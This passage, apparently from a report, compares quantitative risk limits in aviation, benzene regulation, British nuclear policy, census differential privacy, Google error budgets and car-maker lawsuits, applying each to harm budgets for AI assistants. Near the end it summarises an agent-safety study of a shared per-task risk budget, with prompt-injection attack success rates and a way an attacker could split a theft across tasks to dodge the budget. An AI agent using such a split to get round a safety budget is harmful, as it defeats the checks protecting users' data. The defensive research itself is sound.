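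An airplane also has a fixed purpose and approved operating conditions, and its maker calculates failure rates for a typical flight. People constantly find new uses for an assistant, and a new use can bring a kind of harm that the budget doesn't list. Some users also try to cause harm. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events its analysis covers, so the method offers no model for jailbreaks. A modified airplane needs at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. For an assistant whose model changes every few months, that would mean revising the whole table with each release.

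These differences weaken the case for copying the one-in-a-billion figure, as some proposals in a later section would. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe is easier to transfer, because it doesn't depend on a probability. A company could require that no single mistake by a model, filter or reviewer be enough to give someone a working plan for a biological weapon. It would then have to show that its safeguards don't all fail for the same reason.

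## Benzene and nuclear power: limits for a person and for a population

Aviation's limits apply to machine failures, whereas regulators of toxic chemicals and nuclear plants limit harm to people. They can measure that harm as individual risk, the chance of harm to one person, or as population risk, the expected number of people harmed. If hundreds of millions of people use an assistant, individual risk can be tiny even when population risk is large.

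### How American law put numbers on benzene

Benzene, an ingredient of gasoline and many solvents, can cause leukemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA presumed that no level of a carcinogen is safe, so it set the limit as low as industry could manage.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the old level, because "safe" doesn't mean free of risk. For example, they wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be. OSHA could choose its own threshold between those two levels.

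The two examples use different denominators. Five drinks of water a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 8,000, which is only eight times lower than the risk in the gasoline example.

In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled on vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastics. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based its emission limit on the best available technology, while an environmental group argued that the law required zero emissions. Judge Bork (1987), in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, rejected both positions. EPA's lawyer had told the court that if a pollutant caused certain harm at 100 parts per million, EPA could still allow 99 if a lower level would cost far too much. Bork held that EPA must work in two steps:

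1. It decides what level of risk is safe, based on health alone.
2. It sets the standard at that level or lower, with an "ample margin of safety". Only here may it consider cost and technology.

### The 1989 benzene rule

EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) applied these steps to industrial sources of benzene, using three measures:

- **The most exposed person.** Someone who breathed the highest estimated concentration near a plant, 24 hours a day for 70 years, should have a lifetime cancer risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. EPA treats this as a presumption and may depart from it.
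- **Everyone else nearby.** As many people as possible should have a lifetime risk below 1 in a million. EPA considers cost when it decides how far to go.
- **The total.** EPA weighs the expected number of cancer cases a year but sets no limit on it.

EPA had also proposed judging safety only by the total number of cases, with a cap of one a year, but no commenter favored this. Some objected that the total depends on how broadly the regulator defines a type of source, and that a few neighbors could face high risk even when the total is low.

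These are EPA's estimates for the sources it considered:

| Source | Lifetime risk of the most exposed person | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ethylbenzene and styrene plants, no new rule | 2 in 100,000 | 0.003 |
| Storage tanks, before the rule | 4 in 100,000 to 4 in 10,000 | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Storage tanks, after | 3 in 100,000 | 0.04 |
| Coke by-product plants, before | 7 in 1,000 | 2 |
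| Coke by-product plants, after | 2 in 10,000 | 0.05 |
| Equipment leaks, no new rule | 6 in 10,000 | 0.2 |

The estimated risks from coke by-product plants and equipment leaks stayed above 1 in 10,000. EPA accepted both because it believed it had overestimated their emissions. Some commenters had warned that such flexibility would produce inconsistent decisions. EPA replied that estimates with different uncertainties can justify different decisions.

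For storage tanks, EPA rejected the next stricter control, which would have cost about $1.3 million a year and prevented one cancer case a century. That comes to about $130 million per case.

The estimates for coke by-product plants show how small risks add up. After the rule, about 100 people would have a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000, and together they would account for one expected case every 5,000 years. Another 70 million people would each have a lifetime risk below 1 in a million, but together they would account for one expected case every 25 years, or about 80% of the total.

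That 80% may not be real. Bork pointed out that regulators often estimate the effect of low doses by drawing a straight line from the effect of high ones, which shows some risk at every dose even if low doses do no harm. A company doesn't have this problem with an assistant's common errors, because it can count them in a sample of ordinary conversations.

### The British limits

A public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and revised them in 1992. In HSE's usage, people tolerate a risk if they live with it to get some benefit but expect someone to control it and keep reducing it. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

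| Yearly risk of death for one person | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from one large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public's risk from a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

A plant that exceeds the limit for the public can't operate in ordinary circumstances, whatever the cost of fixing it. If the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable. Near the upper limit, the operator must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

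Suppose a measure would prevent one death every ten years, and the operator values a prevented death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £200,000 a year. If the risk were near the limit, the operator would have to spend well above that. Lower risks require less effort, and below 1 in a million HSE normally asks for no further improvement. The approach combines a cap with a price on harm, like some of the proposals for selective prediction. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still applies it.

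For the most exposed person, the British limit is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the American limit is 1 in 10,000 over 70 years. Spread evenly, the American limit is about 1 in 700,000 a year, which is 70 times stricter than the British one and close to the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The comparison is rough, because EPA counts cancers rather than deaths and deliberately uses high estimates of exposure.

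*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the British limits "per plant-year", which a reader could take as the chance that a plant kills anyone in a year. HSE's figure is the risk to each person. If 10,000 neighbors were all at the limit, the plant would be expected to kill one of them every year. Under the other reading, it could kill someone only once in 10,000 years on average.

### Accidents that kill many people

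A limit on each person's risk may not protect against a single large accident. HSE gives the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant. Each shopper spends so little time there that the individual risk is very small, but the building is always full, so an explosion at the plant would be a disaster. HSE also argues that such accidents do harm beyond the deaths, because they disrupt society and raise questions about who was responsible.

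A government committee therefore set a separate limit for ports that handle dangerous substances. It started from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where HSE had studied the risk in unusual detail. The committee judged that an accident killing 500 people was just tolerable at a chance of 1 in 5,000 a year. For other sizes, the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

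highest yearly chance of an accident with at least N deaths = 0.1 / N

The limit on the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 500 for one that kills at least 50 people and 1 in 10,000 for one that kills at least 1,000. The limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so it gives no extra weight to large accidents. To give them extra weight, a regulator could make the limit fall with the square of the number of deaths.

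This choice would matter a lot for an assistant that might help someone start an epidemic. If the Canvey limit were extended to a million deaths, the simple formula would allow a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, and the squared version would allow 1 in 20 billion. The committee drew its line for chemical accidents, so its work gives no reason to prefer either figure at that scale.

The total risk also depends on the number of plants. In 1988 HSE suggested that one major accident in 10,000 years was just tolerable for a whole program of modern reactors. With 20 reactors, that is one in 200,000 years for each. By 1992 it considered a limit for the whole program too hard to specify and favored a limit for each plant, which lets the total risk grow with every new plant. A limit for each AI company would have the same weakness. If ten companies each had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of enabling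 a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 1 in 1,000 per year.

### One in a million, 800 million times

If an assistant exposed each of its 800 million users to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about 800 people would die each year. HSE regards that level of risk as broadly acceptable for one person because it doesn't worry people or change how they behave. For a plant with 10,000 neighbors, it means one death a century, and further spending on safety would achieve little.

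Spending on an assistant's safety can achieve far more, because one improvement protects every user. If a better filter cost $8 million a year and prevented half of the 800 deaths, it would cost one cent per user and $20,000 per death prevented. A company that stopped reducing risk at one in a million would miss many cheap improvements. The duty to reduce an assistant's risk should therefore apply however low the risk already is, and the company should compare the cost of each measure with the total harm it prevents.

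However, the total alone is not enough, because it doesn't show who bears the risk. EPA refused to make it the main test of safety for this reason. HSE similarly says that a national average risk from hang-gliding would be meaningless, since only people who hang-glide face that risk.

The same is true of an assistant's most vulnerable users. OpenAI puts the number of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week at 1.2 million. If this group were the same 1.2 million people all year, and all 800 deaths occurred among them, their yearly risk would be 1 in 1,500, more than six times the British limit for the public.

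Regulators choose between the two measures partly by how the risk is spread. HSE's advice on new buildings near hazardous sites relies mainly on individual risk, because the people in danger are those who will live or work there. For routine releases of radioactive waste, regulators add up the doses of everyone affected, now and in the future, because a release can give very small doses to a great many people.

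HSE's planning advice also shows that a limit for each case can fail to limit the total risk. HSE assessed more than 5,000 proposed developments in 15 years. Each added very little to the national risk, but HSE acknowledged that together they could add a significant amount. Its method didn't explicitly consider this combined risk.

### Users, bystanders and proof of harm

People accept much higher risks when they choose them and enjoy the benefit. HSE puts the risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times its limit for the public. Most users of an assistant also choose to use it, which supports a looser limit for them than for people who live near a plant.

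But a climber knows that climbing is dangerous, while users can't judge an assistant's risks if the company doesn't publish its harm rates. Some users make no real choice, such as a child whose school requires the assistant or a person in a psychotic episode. The looser limit is reasonable only for adults who can find out the risk and decide for themselves.

The benefits can also include better health for the user who bears the risk. As the section on selective prediction showed, declining urgent medical questions may harm more people than answering them. The vinyl chloride ruling is a poor model here. EPA complained that the ruling's first step made it judge whether a risk was acceptable without considering the activity's benefits, which people normally consider. Leaving out benefits matters little for benzene, since breathing it has no health benefit. For medical advice, a company should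 compare users' health with and without the assistant.

A bystander poisoned with an assistant's help is more like the neighbor of a plant, because the bystander neither chose the risk nor gained from it. The strict limit for the public seems fair, but it would hardly constrain the company. EPA could estimate the risk to people within 50 kilometers of a plant, but nobody knows in advance whom a poisoner will choose. If 800 victims a year were spread at random over eight billion people, each person's risk would be one in ten million, about the same as the risk of being killed by lightning in Britain. The limit on harm to bystanders therefore has to apply to the total number of victims.

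Often nobody can prove that an assistant caused a harm, and benzene regulators have the same problem. A doctor usually can't tell whether a particular plant caused a patient's leukemia, and one commenter objected that nobody could ever prove a violation of a one-in-a-million limit. EPA's enforceable standards therefore require seals, floating tank roofs, enclosed equipment and regular leak inspections, and don't depend on counting cancers. A limit on an assistant's bad answers, like the one proposed earlier for users in distress, likewise doesn't require proof that any answer caused harm.

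To choose the level, EPA still needed evidence linking exposure to disease. One study discussed by the Supreme Court found seven more leukemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers exposed to benzene, over 25 years. Without similar research on people who received bad answers, a company can't say whether the risk to a user is one in a million or one in 10,000.

### Where the numbers came from

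HSE observed that large groups of workers in British industry rarely faced a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000. It made this the limit for workers and divided it by ten for the public. The public limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

This reasoning has gaps. The factor of ten is a judgment. Workers may put up with a dangerous job because they have no better one. People who accept the risk of driving haven't agreed to a second risk of the same size. Someone who lived near ten plants, each at the limit, would face the full 1 in 1,000.

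EPA's figure also depended on precedent. The agency surveyed everyday lifetime risks, which ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and concluded that no single factor determines whether a risk is acceptable. It chose 1 in 10,000 partly because many of its earlier decisions had aimed at that level or lower. Two commenters cited a review of 132 federal decisions, in which agencies regulated every chemical that posed a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 to a large population. The limit was therefore consistent with past practice, but past practice could have been too strict or too lax. Other commenters wanted zero risk, or a limit near the lifetime risk of driving, which they put at about 1 in 100.

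Some practitioners object to how companies use such figures, including the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. British regulators say the numbers are aids to judgment. ONR says its targets for nuclear accidents are not legal limits and that operators may use other methods. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which extended the approach beyond nuclear power in 2001, reports that most comments on the draft were favorable and that none identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. This suggests that the numbers are workable but doesn't show that they are right.

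A better defense is that people can challenge a published number. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into another nuclear station at Hinkley Point, argued that a limit of 1 in 10,000 was too lenient for the new station and proposed 1 in 100,000. HSE kept the old limit for industry in general but adopted his figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

Barnes also proposed an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether the operator includes temporary staff and people who never work with radiation. A company could similarly lower its assistant's average risk per user by counting rarely used accounts.

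## The US census and Google's services: budgets that are used up

The nuclear and benzene limits cap a rate that can continue year after year. The US Census Bureau and Google have instead used budgets with a fixed total. Each table the Bureau publishes, or each failed request to a Google service, uses up part of that total, and someone has to decide what happens when nothing is left.

### Privacy loss and its formula

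US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identify a person's answers, but detailed tables can do this indirectly. If only one person on a block is over 80, a table of incomes by age and block reveals that person's income. For the 2020 census, the bureau used differential privacy, which adds random noise to published counts to limit how much they reveal about any one person.

Let D be everyone's answers, and let D′ be the same answers with one person's changed in any way. A publishing method M has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

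P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

At ε = 0, the results don't depend on anyone's answers, so they are perfectly private and useless. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's answers makes any result at most 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, at most 2.7 times. The same factor limits what a snoop can learn. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbor rents could become at most 73% sure after seeing results with ε = 1. (The bureau's version adds one in ten billion to the right-hand side, which makes no practical difference to these examples.)

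When an agency publishes two results from the same answers, adding separate noise to each, the privacy losses add up. The probability of any pair of results is the product of their two probabilities. Changing one person's answers can multiply the first probability by at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can multiply the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). For example, if an agency published the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the 100 figures and get close to the true count.

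Suppose a town has a total budget of ε = 1 for three tables, each with a single count. One person can change each count by at most 1, and a standard method then adds noise with an average size of 1/ε:

| Count | Equal share of ε | Average error | Unequal share of ε | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 0.33 | 3 people | 0.6 | 1.7 people |
| Veterans | 0.33 | 3 people | 0.3 | 3.3 people |
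| People born abroad | 0.33 | 3 people | 0.1 | 10 people |

An error of 10 hardly matters in a town of 20,000, but it would make the count for a block of 30 useless. If the town later wants a fourth table, it has to raise the total, because it can't take back what it has published. The census has the same problem on a larger scale, since each person appears in the counts for a block, a county and a state, and all of these counts use up part of the same total.

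### How the total rose to 19.61

The Census Bureau set this budget for its redistricting data, which states use to draw voting districts. It published the total at each stage, divided between data on people and data on housing:

| Version | People | Housing | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| April 2021 test data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | about 199,000 |
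| Final settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | about 328 million |

Part of the first increase was probably planned, because the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) describes the earlier budget as "development-focused". The second increase followed complaints about the April data. According to the Census Bureau (2021), data users wanted more accurate figures for towns, tribal areas, racial and ethnic groups and occupied homes. The Bureau raised the budget and changed the algorithm to meet many of these requests, but it refused to provide nearly perfect accuracy for single blocks because that would have made effective privacy protection impossible.

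According to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, the decision belonged to the bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, which consists only of senior career executives. The bureau also promised to release the program's code. It could not have released the code for its previous method, which swapped records between places, because that method works only if its settings stay secret.

Alabama sued to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data, claiming it would make the numbers inaccurate. A federal court dismissed the case in 2021 but left the state free to sue again, according to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*. Another court dismissed a Florida challenge in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long (Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026)).

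### What so large a number protects

Suppose a snoop thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a person gave a certain answer. With ε = 12.2, the published data could raise that chance to at most about 17%. With ε = 19.61, the limit is 99.7%, so the guarantee for the whole set of tables is very weak. The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had complained that earlier versions were inaccurate, now objected that the final version offered little privacy. He said the inventors of differential privacy consider such a high ε pointless, according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*.

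However, ε is an upper limit on what anyone could learn from all the tables together, and a real attacker may learn far less. Each table uses only part of the total, so the guarantee for a single table is stronger. But with a total of 19.61, the formula no longer shows whether people are safe. If they are, it is because attackers learn far less than the limit allows, and only experiments with simulated attacks can show that. An AI company could likewise publish a harm limit so loose that it would never have to act on it.

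The increase also shows who tends to influence a public budget. Mapmakers and researchers could compare the test data with earlier counts and point to specific errors, while people whose privacy was slightly weakened had no comparable evidence. Users of an assistant likewise notice refusals more easily than small increases in risk, so a company that invites comments on its harm limit should expect more pressure to loosen it than to tighten it.

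### The 2026 ban on noise

The dispute led to a ban on random noise. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited it in all the bureau's new statistical products, which does not affect the 2020 data. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust. The bureau must now protect people's privacy by "coarsening", which means rounding figures or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

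The cryptographer and privacy researcher Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, wrote a protest with six colleagues. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, uses an invented county with four businesses, a brewery and a bottling company in each of two towns. The county never publishes the number of employees at a single business. It publishes these exact totals, among others:

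- B, for both businesses in the southern town;
- C, for both breweries;
- E, for the northern brewery and the southern bottler, the only publicly owned companies.

C − B is the northern brewery's staff minus the southern bottler's. Adding E cancels out the bottler's staff and leaves twice the brewery's, so the brewery has (C − B + E)/2 employees. If B = 28, C = 20 and E = 32, the brewery has 12. The three totals together reveal this number exactly, although each looks safe alone. Adding noise to the totals would prevent an exact answer.

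Privacy loss therefore accumulates whether or not an agency tracks it, and the ban ended the tracking without solving the problem. The bureau can still avoid such combinations by publishing much less. John Abowd, its former chief scientist and one of Dwork's co-signers, told NPR that the 2030 redistricting data will lose so much detail that most mapmakers will probably find them unusable (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

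### Google's error budgets

Google's budget limits failures of its online services. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for how reliably a service works, and the error budget is the amount of failure that target allows. A 99.9% target allows 0.1%, which is 43.2 minutes of complete outage in 30 days or a million failures in a billion requests.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its first book on reliability, explains why the company doesn't aim for 100% reliability. Someone whose smartphone works 99% of the time can't tell whether a service is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable, and each step toward perfect reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before.

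The budget also settles a conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who know that changes cause outages. Product managers set the target and an automatic monitoring system measures the result. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains. Google's *Implementing SLOs* requires all three groups to approve both the target and a written policy for what happens when the service misses it.

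*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a policy for an imaginary game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate and fix the cause. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation. The policy isn't meant as a punishment, and the team may keep working on new features if, for example, a company-wide network failure caused the outage.

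In practice, the halt can be less strict. A major outage could use a month's budget in one day and block releases for the next month. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that this may be unacceptable and recommends at least slowing releases drastically. If customers are satisfied with the service despite the missed target, a team can also loosen the target, as the Census Bureau did.

### Alerts before the budget is gone

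A complete outage uses up the 99.9% budget in 43 minutes, so the team needs a warning before the monthly total arrives. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* bases its alerts on the burn rate, the speed at which a service uses its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and at a rate of 10, it lasts three. The chapter suggests these starting points:

| Budget used | Within | Burn rate | Response |
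|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

A simpler alert, triggered whenever errors reach 0.1% over ten minutes, could go off 144 times a day on a service that still met its monthly target.

An assistant could use the same alerts for common harms, but harms are harder to count than failed requests. A server records a failed request automatically, whereas a person or an AI has to read an answer to judge whether it was harmful. With a budget of one harmful answer per million, a random sample of a million answers an hour would contain about one harmful answer at a burn rate of 1 and 14 at a rate of 14.4. An AI grader could read a sample of that size, which is about 1% of traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day. But if the grader wrongly flagged one answer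 in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms an hour, give or take 10, and the 13 extra harmful answers would be hard to notice.

Very small budgets run out before anyone can react. A 99.999% target allows only 26 seconds of complete outage in 30 days. Google's remedy is to release a change to 1% of users first, so that an outage caused by the change would take 43 minutes to use up the budget. If an assistant normally uses exactly its full budget each month, an update that multiplied harmful answers by 100 would use up a full month's budget in about seven hours. If only 1% of users got the update, the budget would last about 15 days.

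### Renewal and what happens at zero

The two budgets differ in these ways:

| | 2020 census | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number | A committee of senior career executives | Product managers, with the agreement of developers and reliability engineers |
| What it limits | How much anyone could learn about one person | Failures across all users |
| Does it renew? | No, because published data stay public | Yes, as old failures drop out of the four-week window |
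| What happens at zero | No more tables from the same answers, unless the committee raises the total | A halt to most releases, or a looser target |

Google recommends a rolling window, which always covers the latest four weeks, because users don't forget a large outage when a new month begins. With calendar months, a service could use one full budget on January 31 and another on February 1.

Renewing a budget for outages does little harm, because someone who couldn't open their email for 40 minutes in January is usually no worse off in March. But privacy loss lasts, because a snoop can combine this year's tables with those from ten years ago. If an agency allowed itself ε = 0.1 every month for data about the same people, it would look cautious each month, but the total would reach 12 after ten years.

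A monthly limit on an assistant's harms can hide the same kind of accumulation. Suppose the limit is a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious harm per user each month, and every user's risk is exactly at that limit. The company never exceeds its budget, but if the months are independent, a user has an 11% chance of being harmed within ten years and a 51% chance within 60. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on the assistant, also build up gradually, and a count that restarts every month could miss them.

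A company could therefore add a limit for each user over a year or the life of the account. To enforce it, the company would have to keep a record of sensitive conversations, which creates a privacy risk. It would also need a safe response when someone reaches the limit. Cutting off a person in distress might do more harm than another imperfect answer, so a more cautious model or an offer of human help would be better.

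### What an assistant's budget can borrow

In the census, ε is a worst-case limit for one person, so it adds up over releases but not over people. A release with ε = 1 gives each person the same protection whether a thousand or 300 million people answer. An assistant's expected harms do add up over people, as the first section showed. A company therefore can't treat ε as a count of victims or an average harm rate as a guarantee for each user.

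One user's risk over many conversations is the closest match to the census sum. The chance of at least one harm is at most the sum of the chances in each conversation, even if the conversations are not independent. A company could use this sum as a cautious limit for one person if it had a reliable upper limit for each conversation, but current tests mostly give averages.

Google's approach to unused budget makes sense for outages but not for severe harms. Google wants a service to exceed its target only slightly, because a wide margin means that the team could have released more features or spent less. If the same approach applied to deaths, a company that was ten deaths below its yearly limit could loosen its safeguards in December. Google itself treats some failures differently. It counts profile pictures that don't load as ordinary errors, but would find it appropriate to take down the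 whole service if an app showed one user's private contacts to another. A limit on severe harm should likewise trigger action when a company exceeds it, without entitling the company to cause harm up to that level. The British duty to keep reducing a tolerable risk suits such harms better.

Halting releases may also do little to reduce harm from an assistant. It works for Google because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to Thurgood, so the version already running is usually safer. If an assistant's current model is causing the harm, a freeze keeps that model in use. The company would have to tighten the refusal threshold or return to an earlier model. The freeze should exempt safety fixes, as Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes.

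### A running budget for an agent's task

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can use up a budget within minutes. Looking up a customer, opening a file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but together they can leak private data. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each task a single budget that all its steps share.

Before each step, their system simulates 200 possible outcomes and gives each a risk score. Written rules and an AI model set the score, which is higher for actions that send data outside the company, expose personal information or can't be undone. The system then averages the worst 5% of the scores, with slightly more weight on the highest. If four of 200 outcomes scored 50 and the rest scored zero, the ordinary average would be 1, but the average of the worst ten would be 20.

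The system compares this figure with the remaining budget. If a task started with 20 points and has used 14, the system rejects a step that scores 8, although it would have allowed the same step at the start. The agent must then try a different action. If several attempts fail, the system gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

Pan and colleagues tested budgets from 5 to 10,000 points. Larger budgets let agents complete more of their tasks but also let more attacks through. A budget of about 20 gave the best balance in their view. With that budget, these were the average results for four models on a public test of agent security:

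| Measure | No defense | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through the user's request | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Successful attacks hidden in outside data | 48.60% | 29.73% |
| Tasks completed when nobody attacked | 61.81% | 63.63% |

The budget itself accounted for much of the improvement. When Pan and colleagues removed it but kept the rest of the system, attacks through the user's request succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 81.25% of cases, up from 48.40% with the budget. The full system needed 2.34 times as much computing as an undefended agent.

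A budget of 20 points still doesn't cap the harm rate, since almost half of the direct attacks succeeded within it. The points come from the researchers' scoring rules, so another company couldn't adopt the number without adopting the rules and testing them on its own agents. The budget also renews with every task, so an attacker who divided a theft into five harmless-looking tasks would get five full budgets unless the company also kept a running total for each user or set of data.

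## Ford, General Motors and juries: the cost of writing the number down

If a company writes down how much harm it accepts, an injured person's lawyer can show that document to a jury. In the United States, a jury can add punitive damages to compensation if it finds that a company acted maliciously or recklessly, and a number in the company's own files may help prove that it knew of the danger. This gives companies a practical reason to avoid explicit budgets. The usual evidence comes from two lawsuits against car makers.

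### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with permanent injuries. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge gave him a choice between a new trial and a reduced punitive award of $3.5 million. Grimshaw accepted the reduced award, and the appeal court upheld it.

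According to the popular account, repeated in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), Ford calculated in a memo that moving the fuel tank would cost $11 a car, or $137.5 million in all. In this account, Ford valued each death prevented at $200,000, found that the cost exceeded the benefit and left the tank where it was.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford wrote the memo in 1973, after the accident, for the federal agency that regulates car safety. It dealt with fuel leaks in cars that roll over, not in cars hit from behind, and it covered all manufacturers' vehicles. The memo's figures are consistent with that scope, since $137.5 million at $11 per vehicle is 12.5 million vehicles, several times the number of Pintos Ford ever built. According to WardsAuto, Schwartz also found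 that Pinto fires in rear-end collisions did not kill thousands of people.

The correction doesn't clear Ford. The appeal court, which had to read the evidence in the winning side's favor, described crash tests in which the tank leaked at 21 miles per hour. Ford's managers knew the results. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour by adding a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more space behind the axle. Managers had also discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying such changes. Even if Ford had never put a price on a life, it could have lost the case on the crash tests and the price of the parts.

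### General Motors

In a June 1973 memo about General Motors' own cars, an engineer at the company named Edward Ivey estimated that fires fed by leaking fuel killed up to 500 people a year in them. At $200,000 per death, that came to about $2.40 for each of the 41 million cars on the road. According to Viscusi, Ivey concluded that moving the fuel tank would cost more than it was worth, and the company left it in place.

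In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $107.8 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people who were burned when another driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. Jurors told reporters that General Motors valued life too lightly, and one said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." *Corporate risk analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) called the punitive award the largest ever in a personal injury case, though the trial judge had by then cut it to about $1.1 billion.

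Viscusi has identified more than 100 punitive awards above $100 million. Ten involved cars, and in most of those the company had done a risk analysis. But the list includes only the largest awards, so it can't show how often a company analyzed a risk, went to court and escaped punishment. Large awards also may not last. A California court upheld $290 million in punitive damages against Ford in another case, then reversed itself after a 2003 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, according to FindLaw's *A Recent California Appellate Decision*.

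### Experiments with mock jurors

Viscusi surveyed 489 adults eligible for jury service to isolate the effect of a written analysis, as Feigenson (2003) describes in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*. Every participant read about a car company that knew its faulty electrical system caused ten burn deaths a year and had decided not to change it. In some versions, the company had first compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at either $800,000, based on court awards, or $4 million, based on a government figure.

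Participants punished the company more when it had done an analysis. The median award was ten times as high, and the geometric mean, an average that gives less weight to huge awards, was one and a half times as high. Awards were also larger when the company placed a higher value on its customers' lives. When it valued a life at $4 million instead of $800,000, the median was nearly three times as high and the geometric mean was 20% higher.

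Viscusi's explanation is that jurors wanted to send a message by naming a larger number than the company had used. A juror might award $2 million if the company had used a value of $1 million, and $10 million if it had used $7 million.

The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest. Feigenson points out that the effect of doing an analysis was significant only at p < 0.10, not the usual p < 0.05. Participants also answered a survey, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. Viscusi later gave different scenarios to another 197 people. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), he reported that mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but that the size of the award depended on how the company's analysis was presented at trial.

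Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticized the series of jury experiments that includes this one. Exxon paid for much of the research while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. The case summaries were short and often one-sided. In one experiment, 11 of the 13 sentences favored the injured person. The experiments also didn't let the defense suggest a lower award, which other researchers had found leads jurors to award less. Punitive awards are also rare in practice. Vidmar and a colleague counted about 23 a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, fewer than two of them in cases about defective products.

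The experiments therefore make it plausible that a written analysis increases the punishment, but they can't predict by how much.

### Why the calculation offends people

Viscusi blames hindsight because, after an accident, jurors may compare a known victim's death with a few dollars per car, while the company had weighed those dollars against a small chance of a death. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the finding for the sake of argument but doubted this explanation. Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. All of Viscusi's participants knew the outcome, and only the company's reasoning varied, so this bias doesn't easily explain why one group awarded more than another. MacCoun suggested that jurors and risk analysts may have different values.

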